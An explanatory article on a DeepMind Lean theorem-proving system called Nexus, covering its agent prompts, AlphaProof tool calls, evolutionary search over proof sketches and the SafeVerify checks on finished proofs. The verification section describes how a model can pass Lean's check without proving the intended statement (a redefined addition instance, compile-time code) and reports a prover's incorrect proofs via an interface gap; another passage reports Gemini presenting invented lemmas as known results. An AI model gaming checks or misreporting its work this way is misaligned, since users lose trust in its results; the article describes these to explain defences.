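The instructions for agent A fill about a page and describe the model as an expert in mathematics and Lean. The model's task is to modify the file until no `sorry` remains. The most emphatic instruction is that the code must compile at the end of the session, or the program will discard the session. If the model cannot finish the proof, it should leave a file that compiles and record its findings, plans or solutions in comments, because later sessions will receive only the file.

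The mathematical advice for a model that gets stuck is to study special cases, or to state generalizations and variants of the problem as new lemmas and try to prove them. The model should prefer a clever argument to a long check of many cases. It must not add `import` lines, since Mathlib is already available, and it may edit only between the markers.

Much of the remaining text is encouragement to persist. It includes a warning that some of the problems may be open, followed by a mention of George Dantzig, a mathematician who as a student solved two famous unsolved problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. According to the prompt, the model might likewise solve a problem "simply by not knowing it was considered impossible".

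DeepMind also instructs the model to use its tools exhaustively, never to postpone work while it can still make edits, and to act "as if there is no next session", even though it also asks the model to leave notes for the next session. The first set of instructions is meant to keep the model from stopping early and leaving the hard part for later, while the notes are meant to give the next session something useful to work from. Tsoukalas and colleagues compare agents and models but not different wordings of the prompt, so their experiments do not show whether the story about Dantzig helps.

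### Parallel subagents

Agent A can run many copies of this loop at once. Each copy is a prover subagent that starts from the same input file and shares no sketches, lemmas or notes with the others. As soon as one finds a valid proof, the program stops the rest.

Running several copies helps because the model's output is partly random. If one subagent has a probability p of proving a theorem within its budget, the probability that at least one of N subagents succeeds is

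1 − (1 − p)^N

With N = 10, this is about 0.89 for p = 0.2 but only about 0.10 for p = 0.01. If the model cannot produce the proof at all, extra copies only add to the cost.

Liu and colleagues compared revision with repeated fresh attempts on Putnam problem B4. In one setup, a model wrote an informal proof and revised it after a second model criticized it. In the other, the model wrote new proofs independently. Revision led to a complete Lean proof within five rounds, while ten independent attempts did not. The result favours letting each subagent revise its own file instead of starting over after every failure, although it covers only one problem and the criticism came from a language model rather than from Lean. Agent A combines the two methods by having its subagents revise their own proofs independently of one another.

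Keeping the subagents independent makes the program simple and prevents a bad idea in one from spreading to the others, but it also wastes work. If a proof needs two difficult lemmas, and one subagent proves the first while another proves the second, each must still prove the missing lemma itself because neither can see the other's file.

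## AlphaProof as a tool for filling gaps

Agent B is agent A with AlphaProof added as a tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro still plans the proof and edits the file, but it can leave an intermediate claim as `sorry` and call AlphaProof to prove it. AlphaProof searches for a proof of each claim separately. Agent D has the same tool.

General language models such as Gemini are good at finding an argument, while specialized provers such as AlphaProof are good at getting short pieces of Lean exactly right. According to *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025), general models at the time could solve about 83% of the problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition, in ordinary language, while the best public provers could solve only 13% in Lean.

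The 2026 paper *Formal Conjectures*, which describes the collection that supplied the Erdős problems, gives newer figures for the models in Nexus. Its test set has 100 statements, half of them known research results and most of the rest simple checks of definitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 22.2% of them when it wrote whole proofs without feedback from Lean. AlphaProof alone proved up to 48.7%, and a development version of Nexus that combined the two proved 66.0%. The gain over Gemini alone cannot all be attributed to AlphaProof, because Nexus also gave Gemini compiler errors and used evolutionary search. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proved 68.0% with Lean tools but without AlphaProof.

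AlphaProof can't replace the planner on hard problems. Run alone, it solved none of the nine Erdős problems that agent D solved.

### Three possible replies

Suppose the target theorem is that n² < 2ⁿ for every natural number n from 5 upwards. Gemini might plan a proof by induction with two open claims, one for the first case and one for the step:

```
theorem sq_lt_pow (n : ℕ) (hn : 5 ≤ n) : n ^ 2 < 2 ^ n := by
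  have base : 5 ^ 2 < 2 ^ 5 := by sorry
  have step : ∀ k : ℕ, (k + 1) ^ 2 < 2 * k ^ 2 := by sorry
  ...
```

The omitted lines combine the two claims. If k² < 2ᵏ, then `step` gives (k + 1)² < 2k² < 2 · 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹.

Gemini calls AlphaProof through a tool named `attempt_goals_with_alphaproof`. In the pseudocode that Tsoukalas and colleagues published for agent D, a single call sends AlphaProof every goal in the file that still has a `sorry`. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message for each one.

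The claim `base` is just 25 < 32, so AlphaProof finds a proof immediately. The program replaces the `sorry` with this proof, and Lean checks it like any other part of the file. Gemini doesn't have to copy or interpret the proof.

The claim `step` is false for k = 0, where it becomes 1 < 0, and also for k = 1 and k = 2. AlphaProof can therefore prove the claim's negation and return that as a disproof. The program can't insert a disproof in the sketch, so it adds the disproof to the text that Gemini receives next. Gemini can then make the claim true by adding the missing assumption 5 ≤ k, which the induction already supplies.

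AlphaProof fails when its search ends without a proof or a disproof. The `sorry` stays in place, and the program annotates that goal with a written message about the attempt. Gemini can split the goal into smaller claims, try to prove it directly, or change the plan.

### What a disproof adds

A failure message doesn't show whether a claim is false or merely too hard to prove. A true claim is worth more work, but further attempts to prove a false one are wasted, along with any work on other claims that are useful only in combination with it. Agent A never receives a disproof from outside. It can prove the negation of a claim itself, but only if its own reasoning first suggests that the claim may be false.

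Some systems rely on a language model's judgment instead. When Hilbert's specialized prover fails on a subgoal, a general model judges whether the subgoal is true and correctly stated. Varambally and colleagues report that this check commonly catches missing assumptions and errors caused by Lean's arithmetic conventions, such as subtraction that stops at zero. The model can also recognize claims whose falsehood is too hard to prove in a short formal search. But if it judges wrongly, the system abandons a good plan or keeps working on a hopeless one. A formal disproof establishes that the subgoal is false, and it often contains a counterexample that suggests a repair.

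A disproof refutes only one claim in one plan, so the theorem may still be true and provable another way. In the example above, the theorem holds even though the first version of `step` is false.

Disproofs can also reveal that a problem is badly stated. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof on their collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs. Most of the results they inspect expose errors in the statements rather than new mathematics. For instance, a disproof of an easy special case suggests that someone has defined a term incorrectly.

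### How Gemini prepares the goals

The instructions for agent D describe AlphaProof as a tool for "mathematically straightforward steps" and tell Gemini to use it frequently. Gemini should divide even easy-looking arguments into simple subgoals. It must not cover several steps of reasoning with one `sorry` or assert anything false.

Another instruction is to remove irrelevant assumptions before each `sorry`. AlphaProof receives a goal together with everything that Lean lists as known at that point. In the example, the goal for `step` looks like this:

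```
n : ℕ
hn : 5 ≤ n
base : 5 ^ 2 < 2 ^ 5
⊢ ∀ (k : ℕ), (k + 1) ^ 2 < 2 * k ^ 2
```

The first three lines are irrelevant to the claim, which is about k. A long proof may have dozens of such lines, and each gives the search more useless tactics to try. But removing too much can make a true goal false. If the claim were about n, it would need the assumption `hn`, and if that were removed, AlphaProof could correctly disprove the resulting goal.

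Gemini does not always follow these instructions. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best-rated sketches from a random sample of problems that agent D failed to solve. Gemini had often moved the whole difficulty into a single helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, despite an explicit instruction not to. Such a lemma is as hard as the open problem, so AlphaProof has no realistic chance of proving it. In other sketches, Gemini left lemmas unproved and described them in comments as known results from the literature, but it had made them up.

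### Limits on the search

In agent D, Gemini can make at most 5 calls to AlphaProof and 90 search-and-replace edits in one episode. Each call can cover every open goal in the file, so AlphaProof can try more than five goals in total. If it fails to prove a goal, it will probably fail again on the next call unless Gemini edits the file first.

AlphaProof typically gets 400 simulations (rounds of its tree search) per goal. Each request also has a hard time limit, after which the program stops waiting. Both limits are meant to keep the system from stalling on goals that are intractable or that Gemini should never have proposed.

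The benchmark results in *Formal Conjectures* indicate roughly how many proofs such a small budget misses. A slightly updated AlphaProof proved 43.1% of the 100 statements with 1,000 simulations each and 48.7% with 16,000, so sixteen times as much search added less than six percentage points. These were complete statements rather than fragments of a larger proof, and the smallest budget tested was more than twice what Nexus normally allows. Even so, the results suggest that most of the proofs AlphaProof can find turn up early in the search, and that splitting a difficult goal may be a better use of computing than searching longer.

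AlphaProof also runs without test-time reinforcement learning, the method that trains it further on variants of the problem at hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues say they preferred to use the computing for the language model. In the benchmark, 1,000 simulations took about 0.05 TPU-hours, or three minutes on one chip, so 400 would take little more than a minute. Kripner and Straka put test-time training at 500 TPU-days per problem, which is hundreds of thousands of times as much, even allowing for different generations of chips. That much computing might be reasonable for one Olympiad problem, but Gemini keeps producing small goals and abandons many of them when it changes its plan.

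Nexus probably misses some proofs because of this choice. *Aristotle*, the report on another Lean prover, describes a similar method that retrains the prover between attempts, using its searches on the main problem and all the proposed lemmas. After this training, the system solved difficult problems that it had not solved before with the same amount of search. The training also helped with unfamiliar definitions that have few supporting theorems in Lean, which are common in research. Nexus instead relies on Gemini to break such goals down.

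### The shared cache

Independent subagents often need the same small facts. In agent D, a shared cache saves AlphaProof from proving them repeatedly.

The program identifies each goal by a hash, a short code computed from the exact statement to prove and the exact list of available variables and assumptions, as Lean represents them. When an episode ends, the program collects every remaining `sorry` in the sketch, computes the hashes of their goals and looks them up. If AlphaProof has already proved or disproved the same goal for any subagent, the program reuses the result. It sends the new goals to AlphaProof all at once and stores the results.

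This final round happens after Gemini stops editing, so agent D can complete a proof that Gemini left unfinished. If the cache and AlphaProof together close every gap, the program assembles the full proof and passes it to SafeVerify. Otherwise, it saves the sketch with its remaining gaps and AlphaProof's feedback on each.

The cache avoids some of the duplicated work in agent A, but only when goals match exactly. If one subagent leaves the irrelevant assumption `base` in the goal for `step` and another removes it, the two goals have different hashes even though the same tactics would prove both. Removing irrelevant assumptions therefore helps the cache as well as the search.

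The program reuses only proofs and disproofs, which stay valid as long as the goal is the same. A failure means only that one limited search found nothing, so a later search might still succeed.

### An episode on Erdős problem 125

Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate the process with an example from work on Erdős problem 125, which asks whether certain sums of numbers with restricted digits have positive density. Gemini starts from the current file, reasons about the problem in ordinary language and writes a sketch with four open goals. It then calls AlphaProof, which proves three of them and fails on the fourth.

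Gemini keeps the plan and splits the fourth goal into three simpler lemmas. On the second call, AlphaProof reports success on all six goals, which fits the three it had proved before plus the three new lemmas. No `sorry` remains, and Gemini ends the episode with a short summary of the attempt in ordinary language.

The failure on the first call was useful because it showed that three parts of the plan were sound and which part needed more detail. AlphaProof needed only smaller goals to finish the proof, not a longer search or further training. However, this is a successful example that the team selected for illustration, and in most of the 353 problems, splitting goals did not lead to a proof.

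### Earlier systems that separate planning from proving

The idea of having a language model outline a proof and a specialized prover fill it in goes back at least to *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which used Isabelle rather than Lean. OpenAI's Codex model translated an informal proof, written by a person or a language model, into a formal sketch with gaps. An automatic prover then tried to fill every gap using eleven standard tactics and Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls several conventional theorem provers. This prover solved 20.9% of the MiniF2F test problems alone, 39.3% with sketches based on human proofs, and 38.9% with sketches based on proofs written by a language model. If it could not fill a gap, the attempt failed, and the system tried another sketch, up to 100 per problem, without telling Codex which gap had caused the failure.

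Hilbert can split a problem repeatedly. Varambally and colleagues objected that earlier systems split a problem only once and got stuck if a piece was still too hard. Their system first gives each piece to a specialized prover. If the prover fails and the general model classifies the piece as correct, the general model tries to write a short proof. If that also fails, the system splits the piece again and repeats the procedure. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, Hilbert solved 99.2% of the MiniF2F test problems. The same prover without a planner solved 92.2%, using 8,192 attempts per problem.

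Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, is closer still to agent B. Its language model writes an informal proof, breaks it into a series of lemmas with very short proofs and states each lemma in Lean. A tree search then tries to prove the lemmas and can also try to prove the negation of a goal. If the theorem remains unproved, the system marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts the model to write a new list that keeps the proved ones. It also prompts the model to consider whether the strategy was wrong or the lemmas were too large.

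Hilbert and Aristotle both follow a fixed sequence of stages. In Nexus, Gemini decides when to call AlphaProof and how to use the result, and between calls it can rewrite the plan, a definition or a single line. This flexibility depends on a language model that can write and repair Lean without much help, but such a model also needs a specialized prover less.

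## Evolutionary search over unfinished proofs

The prover subagents of agents C and D can build on one another's work, unlike the independent subagents of agents A and B. Every valid sketch goes into a shared database, and each new episode starts from one of these sketches, whichever subagent wrote it. A program called the controller picks the starting sketches and favours the promising ones, so it needs a way to compare unfinished proofs.

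### AlphaEvolve

The method comes from AlphaEvolve, an earlier Google DeepMind system (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of the better ones and adds the copies to the population. AlphaEvolve's candidates are computer programs, and language models write the alterations. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. To search for the largest network with a certain property, for example, the user could write a function that runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting network has the property, and returns the network's size.

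In each round, AlphaEvolve takes a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for a change to the parent. Then it applies the change, evaluates the new program and stores it with its score. The EVOLVE-BLOCK markers in Nexus's input files also come from AlphaEvolve, where they show which parts of a program the model may rewrite.

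AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies pairs of numbers 64 times, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs only 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It did this by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods, and the successful program resulted from 15 changes. A program's score depended on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starting points, so a change that helped it reach 49 more reliably counted as progress.

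Researchers had used AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof together before Nexus. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes work on the finite field Kakeya problem in which AlphaEvolve found a pattern, Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof, and AlphaProof formalized it in Lean. In Nexus, agents C and D apply evolution to the Lean file itself.

### Why an unfinished proof has no obvious score

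A matrix program can score slightly better than its parent, but Lean has no comparable measure of progress on a proof. It reports whether a file compiles and whether any `sorry` remains. If finished proofs scored 1 and everything else scored 0, every sketch in the database would score 0 until the search ended.

Counting the remaining placeholders would give different scores to different sketches, but often the wrong ones. Take the theorem that for every n there is a prime larger than n. This sketch follows Euclid's idea of looking at the prime factors of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n:

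```
theorem bigger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime := by
  have h1 : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n.factorial + 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → p ≤ n → ¬ p ∣ n.factorial + 1 := by sorry
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hd⟩ := h1
  exact ⟨p, lt_of_not_ge (fun h => h2 p hp h hd), hp⟩
```

The claim `h1` is that some prime divides n! + 1, and `h2` is that no prime up to n does. Both are routine, and the last two lines combine them into the theorem. Here is another sketch of the same theorem:

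```
theorem bigger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime := by
  have key : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n + 1 ≤ p := by sorry
  obtain ⟨p, hp, h⟩ := key
  exact ⟨p, h, hp⟩
```

It has only one `sorry`, but `key` is the theorem itself in slightly different words. Scoring sketches by their number of gaps would rank this sketch above Euclid's.

Evolutionary search may make little progress even when a theorem contains a number to improve. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports an attempt to use an evolutionary program called ShinkaEvolve to improve a Lean-checked bound on the Korenblum constant, a number from complex analysis. The run started from the published bound of 0.3554 and evaluated 103 programs, of which 15 failed and 88 passed with exactly the starting value. The 88 were tied because Claude Opus 4.7 had repeated the starting proof with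 cosmetic edits. This was a single run in which the model had no tools, but it shows that a numerical score helps only if small edits can change it.

Agents C and D use a language model's judgements in place of the missing score. AlphaEvolve could already use such judgements for qualities that are hard to measure, such as a program's simplicity, but only as an optional addition to the evaluation function. In Nexus, the rating of an unfinished proof depends entirely on them.

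### How the raters judge sketches

The judges are rater subagents, copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is faster and cheaper than the Gemini 3.1 Pro model that writes the proofs. Each rater ranks seven sketches of the same problem from best to worst, with ties allowed, which gives 21 pairwise comparisons. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that seven was a good compromise between getting more information from each call and keeping the prompt short.

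The rater's prompt gives three criteria in descending order of importance:

1. **Strategy.** The approach should extend to the full theorem. Raters penalize sketches that depend on brute-force computation, such as checking the first thousand cases of a statement about all numbers. The prompt also tells them that the search should explore several promising lines of reasoning.
2. **Decomposition.** Raters judge what each remaining `sorry` leaves unproved, since some gaps matter much more than others.
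3. **Logical correctness.** The plan should be valid, and its steps should build towards the theorem.

In the prompt, a gap is good if it covers a routine or technical task, and bad if it covers a "miracle", meaning the core insight of the proof. Both gaps in Euclid's sketch are good, while `key` is bad. A sketch with good gaps should rank above one that has no gaps but follows a dead-end strategy, even if AlphaProof has failed to close those gaps. A sketch of the whole theorem without gaps would be a finished proof, so this rule presumably applies to sketches that fully prove some special cases without getting closer to the general case.

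Logical correctness can reasonably come last because Lean has already checked every step outside the gaps, and Gemini can often repair a false intermediate claim by adding an assumption. A strategy that cannot reach the theorem is harder to fix. The prompt still lists false claims and circular reasoning among the serious flaws.

Raters also receive the results of AlphaProof's attempts to fill the gaps. Their prompt includes instructions to ignore timeouts and not to judge a sketch bad just because an attempt failed. Without these instructions, they might favour plans made of trivial goals, which AlphaProof can prove easily, over plans that address the real difficulty.

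The ranking depends on the model's judgement and only compares sketches with each other, so even the top-rated sketch may be far from a proof. The best-rated sketches for unsolved problems often had the whole difficulty hidden in one helper lemma, which the raters should penalize. The raters may have missed this, or every sketch for those problems may have had the same fault.

### Turning rankings into ratings

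The controller needs one number for each sketch, but it receives many separate rankings, each covering only seven sketches, and some of them contradict each other. It combines them using the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings. The model gives every sketch s a positive number λₛ, its strength. The probability that s comes first in a group is its share of the group's total strength. The same rule then determines second place among the sketches that are left, and so on. For a group of P sketches, numbered in the order in which a rater ranks them, the probability of the complete ranking is

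```
      λ₁                λ₂                     λ_P
─────────────── × ─────────────── × … × ───
λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_P    λ₂ + … + λ_P              λ_P
```

Suppose three sketches have strengths 6, 3 and 1. The chance that a rater ranks them in that order is 6/10 × 3/4 × 1, or 45%. The chance of the reverse order is 1/10 × 3/9 × 1, or about 3%. Because the model gives unlikely rankings some probability, a single bad judgement does not ruin a sketch's rating.

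The controller knows the rankings and has to work back to the strengths. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each strength before anyone has ranked the sketch, and updates it with the rankings to get a posterior. Nexus builds the prior from gamma distributions, a family of distributions for positive numbers. Gamma(a, b) has a shape a and a rate b, and its average is a/b. The prior has two layers:

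```
λₛ ~ Gamma(1, rₛ)
rₛ ~ Gamma(1, 1)
```

Here ~ means "has the distribution", and each sketch has its own auxiliary number rₛ. Averaged over all possible values of rₛ, the probability that λₛ is greater than x is 1/(1 + x). Half of all new sketches should therefore have a strength above 1, and one in eleven above 10. If rₛ were fixed at 1, only about one in 22,000 would exceed 10. Letting rₛ vary allows for a few sketches that are far better than the rest.

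### Gibbs sampling and the Elo formula

The posterior has no simple formula, because the probability of each ranking depends jointly on the strengths of all the sketches in it. The controller approximates the posterior by Gibbs sampling, which draws a random value for one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. After many rounds, how often a value occurs approximates its posterior probability.

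Tsoukalas and colleagues use a sampler from François Caron and Arnaud Doucet, who showed in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) that extra random variables make each draw easy. The Bradley–Terry model is the version of Plackett–Luce for comparing two items at a time. With the priors above, one round works like this:

1. For every place except the last in every past ranking, draw a random waiting time. Its average is 1 divided by the total strength of the sketches still competing for that place.
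2. For every sketch, draw a new strength λₛ from Gamma(1 + wₛ, rₛ + Tₛ). Here wₛ is the number of rankings in which s did not come last, and Tₛ is the sum of the waiting times for all the places for which s was competing.
3. For every sketch, draw a new rₛ from Gamma(2, 1 + λₛ).

A sketch that usually ranks first is a candidate for only one place per ranking, so its Tₛ stays small and its strength tends to be large. A sketch that usually ranks near the bottom is a candidate for almost every place, so it has a large Tₛ, which lowers its strength.

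The controller discards the first 200 rounds, because they still depend on the arbitrary starting values, and keeps the next 1,000. The average of a sketch's 1,000 sampled strengths, λₛᵐᵉᵃⁿ, determines its rating:

```
Eloₛ = 1200 + 400 · log₁₀(λₛᵐᵉᵃⁿ)
```

The name and the scale come from the Elo ratings of chess players. The logarithm log₁₀ counts powers of ten, so a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points:

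| Mean strength | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 |
| 1 | 1200 |
| 3.16 | 1400 |
| 10 | 1600 |
| 100 | 2000 |

If two sketches have strengths of 10 and 1, the model expects a rater to prefer the stronger one 10 times out of 11.

The prior distribution, 1/(1 + x), has such a heavy upper tail that its average is not finite. For a sketch that no rater has seen, the mean of 1,000 samples therefore depends mostly on the few largest and is usually well above 1. As a result, the published formula tends to give new sketches a rating above 1200, which improves their chance of an early turn. Low rankings then bring the rating down.

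Raters sometimes declare ties, which the Plackett–Luce model does not allow, so the controller breaks them at random, weighted by the current strengths. Some versions of the model handle ties directly, including the one in *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022), but random tie-breaking is simpler and probably does little harm if ties are rare.

### Which sketches the raters see

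Nexus uses Thompson sampling to choose the seven sketches for each ranking. The controller draws a random strength for each sketch from that sketch's posterior and picks the sketch with the highest draw. It does this seven times, with fresh draws each time. Choosing the sketches at random would waste many calls on working out the exact order of hopeless ones.

Suppose one sketch has won many rankings, and its draws fall between 8 and 12. A newer sketch has an average strength of 4, but there is little evidence for that estimate, so its draws range from 0.5 to 15. The established sketch usually has the higher draw, but sometimes the newer one does, and a rater then ranks it, which gives more evidence of its strength. A sketch whose draws stay close to 0.5 is almost never selected. As the rankings accumulate, the newer sketch's draws fall in a narrower range that better reflects how good it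 is.

Successive rounds of Gibbs sampling produce similar values, so the controller uses only every 25th round for these draws. If one strong sketch still wins several of the seven draws, the controller keeps one copy and gives the other places to the sketches whose strength is most uncertain, meaning those with the highest posterior variance.

### Choosing the next parent

The ratings also determine which sketch a prover subagent edits next. If the controller always chose the highest-rated sketch, all the subagents would work on variations of the same idea, and a mistake by the raters could stall the search. If it ignored the ratings, most episodes would go to weak sketches.

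The controller first narrows the choice to the 64 sketches with the highest Elo ratings. It rescales their ratings to run from 0 to 1 and then computes a score for each sketch, using a formula called P-UCB (Predictor + Upper Confidence Bound):

```
score = q + c · √(ΣVᵢ) / (v + 1)
```

Here, q is the rescaled rating, and v is the number of times the controller has already chosen this sketch as a parent. ΣVᵢ is the total number of these visits across all 64 sketches, and the square root applies only to this total. The constant c, which Nexus sets to 0.2, controls how strongly the formula favours sketches with few visits. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose this value and the limit of 64 by trial and error.

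Suppose the 64 sketches have ratings from 1300 to 1700 and a total of 100 visits, so that c · √(ΣVᵢ) is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The highest-rated sketch has q = 1 and 19 visits, so its score is 1 + 2/20 = 1.1. A sketch rated 1420 has q = 120/400 = 0.3 and no visits, so its score is 0.3 + 2/1 = 2.3, and the controller ranks it higher. Its score drops to about 1.3 after one visit and about 0.97 after two, which is below the score of the highest-rated sketch.

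The example is typical because an unvisited sketch gets a large bonus. Once the 64 sketches have more than 100 visits in total, an unvisited sketch always scores higher than a visited one, whatever their ratings. A new sketch therefore gets at least one episode soon after it enters the top 64. The ratings mainly determine which sketches reach that group and which of them get repeated attempts. When a sketch has 19 of 100 total visits, its bonus is only 0.1, and its rating accounts for nearly all of its score.

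AlphaProof's tree search uses a similar formula to choose tactics, but it multiplies the bonus by the probability its network assigns to each tactic. Nexus gives the same bonus to every sketch with the same number of visits. AlphaProof also updates a tactic's average value according to what the search finds below it. In Nexus, each descendant gets its own rating, and how well it turns out does not change its parent's rating. A parent that produces nothing useful gets lower priority only as its visits add up or as better sketches overtake it.

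### One cycle of agent D

Agent D normally runs ten prover subagents. Suppose one of them has just finished an episode and the controller picks the sketch rated 1420 as its next parent. The controller also takes two auxiliary sketches from the database as inspiration.

It then assembles the prompt from the problem, the parent's Lean code and plain-language plan, and earlier attempts with AlphaProof's feedback on them. The prompt also includes an instruction to work out where those attempts failed. Gemini can use a proved lemma from an auxiliary sketch if the parent needs it.

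The controller also adds an instruction that varies randomly between episodes, as AlphaEvolve does. Tsoukalas and colleagues give three examples: "decompose unsolved goals", "combine ideas from prior attempts" and "try a completely new approach". Two subagents given the same parent can therefore work in different directions. With the first instruction, Gemini keeps the parent's plan and breaks up its gaps, while the last may lead it to abandon the plan.

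The episode then runs as in agent B, with Gemini editing the file and calling AlphaProof. The prompt suggests that Gemini make eight to ten small changes, and further edits if the file does not compile.

A sketch that fails validation never enters the database. If the sketch passes, the system makes a final attempt to close its gaps using the shared cache and AlphaProof. A complete, valid proof ends the search for all the subagents.

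Otherwise, the controller adds the new sketch to the database, along with its gaps and AlphaProof's feedback on each gap. The parent stays in the database, so later episodes can still start from it or from any other version in the top 64. Unlike in agent A, a bad edit therefore only adds a weak sketch.

Eventually a rater samples the new sketch, compares it with six others and reports a ranking, and the controller uses the ranking to recalculate the strengths. Provers and raters run at the same time, so during one subagent's long episode, others may add several sketches and the raters may change the order of the top 64. Agent C runs the same kind of cycle without AlphaProof.

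## How a finished proof is checked

When Nexus returns a finished proof, programs can check whether the file compiles and whether it completely proves the theorem in the input file, but a person has to check whether that theorem means what the people who posed the problem intended.

*Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace for writing Lean proofs with AI that labels theorems by stage. A theorem is "formalized" if its file compiles without `sorry`, and "verified" if it also passes SafeVerify, the checking tool that Nexus uses. It becomes "audited" only when a mathematician has reviewed it. No program can set this label, and Lea removes it if anyone later changes the statement or the code behind it.

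### Why compiling is not enough

This invented file compiles, although its theorem looks plainly false:

```
instance badAdd : Add ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => 0⟩

theorem double_is_zero (n : ℕ) : n + n = 0 := rfl
```

The first line redefines addition on the natural numbers so that every sum is 0. The proof, `rfl`, works when both sides of an equation are equal by definition. The file contains no `sorry` and no extra axiom, and the kernel correctly accepts it because the theorem is true of the new addition. In Nexus's input files, the first editable block comes before the target theorem, so Gemini could insert such a line without changing the theorem's text. The *Formal Conjectures* paper mentions that a model can use redefinitions of this kind to pass the kernel's check without proving the intended statement.

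Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation, which is how users write their own tactics. Such a program can alter the environment, Lean's record of the definitions and theorems it has accepted, and could add a theorem that the kernel never checked. The *SafeVerify* entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists this, along with extra axioms and faulty tactics, as a reason not to rely on the compiler alone.

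Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends different precautions for honest and malicious proof attempts. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, and even bugs in its tactics, but no code written only to get around the system. A malicious attempt is written to mislead the reader or exploit a bug.

A language model can produce the second kind of file without intending to deceive. Nexus makes many attempts and stops at the first file that passes, so any trick that passes would end the search just as a proof would. Kripner and Straka's prover found its 12 incorrect proofs this way, through a gap in its interface with Lean. It therefore makes sense to check the output of such a search as if it were malicious, and the Nexus pseudocode labels its integrity check "Check for hacks".

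### The checks in order

Lean compiles the file after every edit. In agent D, the program checks at the end of each episode that Gemini has not altered the target theorem, although the file may still contain gaps marked `sorry`. SafeVerify compares the proof with the original file only after the cache and AlphaProof have closed every gap.

Agent A runs SafeVerify at the end of every episode. SafeVerify normally rejects `sorry`, so agent A presumably uses a more permissive setting for unfinished sketches. Users can edit the tool's list of permitted axioms.

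Tsoukalas and colleagues run Lean in isolated Docker containers. SafeVerify could not replace these containers because it examines files that Lean has already compiled, so it cannot stop harmful code from running during compilation. Its documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox first.

Each sandbox contains Lean 4.27 and Pantograph, an interface that lets other programs send code to Lean and read the results. Keeping the version fixed matters because an update to Lean or its libraries can change the meaning of a statement or stop it from compiling. DeepMind dropped eight machine-translated problems from one of its experiments after a Lean upgrade made them incompatible.

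### What SafeVerify compares

SafeVerify takes two compiled files. The target is the original problem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the submission is the file that should solve it. The tool first replays both files, sending each of their definitions and theorems to the kernel again. If a program added an unchecked theorem to the environment, the kernel can then reject it.

SafeVerify then searches the submission for every definition and theorem in the target. Each must have the same name, kind and type. Since a theorem's type is its statement, this comparison would catch the trick with `badAdd`. The two theorems look identical as text, but the submission's compiled statement refers to `badAdd` where the target's refers to ordinary addition.

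Definitions must also keep their content, so a model cannot make a problem easier by changing what "prime" means. The exception is a definition that depends on `sorry` in the target, because the submission is supposed to complete it. If a finished definition g uses an unfinished definition f, then g also depends on `sorry`, and SafeVerify allows the submission to rewrite both, even though the user may have intended only f to change.

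SafeVerify also checks that a submission uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out `sorry` and any axiom the model has added. It also rules out `native_decide`, a tactic that depends on an additional axiom. The tactic runs a calculation as ordinary compiled code and trusts the result, so there is no proof term for the kernel to check. SafeVerify therefore rejects some correct proofs that rely on large calculations, unless someone replaces the `native_decide` steps with explicit proofs.

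SafeVerify can also reject definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, which might run forever. This check is mainly for programs submitted with proofs of their correctness.

By default, SafeVerify does not replay the libraries a file imports, so a user has to trust the installed copy of Mathlib. Gemini has instructions not to add imports.

SafeVerify also relies on Lean's own kernel. People have found and fixed flaws in proof checkers before, so also running an independent checker adds some protection. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents such a checker, written in Lean, that runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's own kernel.

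### Does the statement mean what people intended?

A proof can pass all these checks and still establish a different statement from the one intended. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, call this "semantic hallucination" when an AI system has written the Lean code. Their example is the equation 3/2 = 1.5. If the translator does not specify the type of number, Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers and rounds the quotient down, so the translation can end up as 3/2 = 1, which is provable in Lean.

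Human translators make similar mistakes. One definition in Formal Conjectures was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true. The maintainers corrected the definition to cover only the coefficients up to the degree.

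By late 2026, 291 misformalizations had been fixed. In 252 cases, the original problem was clear and the translation was wrong. In another 23, the source left out a condition that specialists would take for granted, and in 16 the source contained the error.

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution to the collection before it is published, but their review misses some errors. A later audit of the collection's test set of 100 mostly solved statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so an AI system's proof of one of them could be mistaken for a proof of the original.

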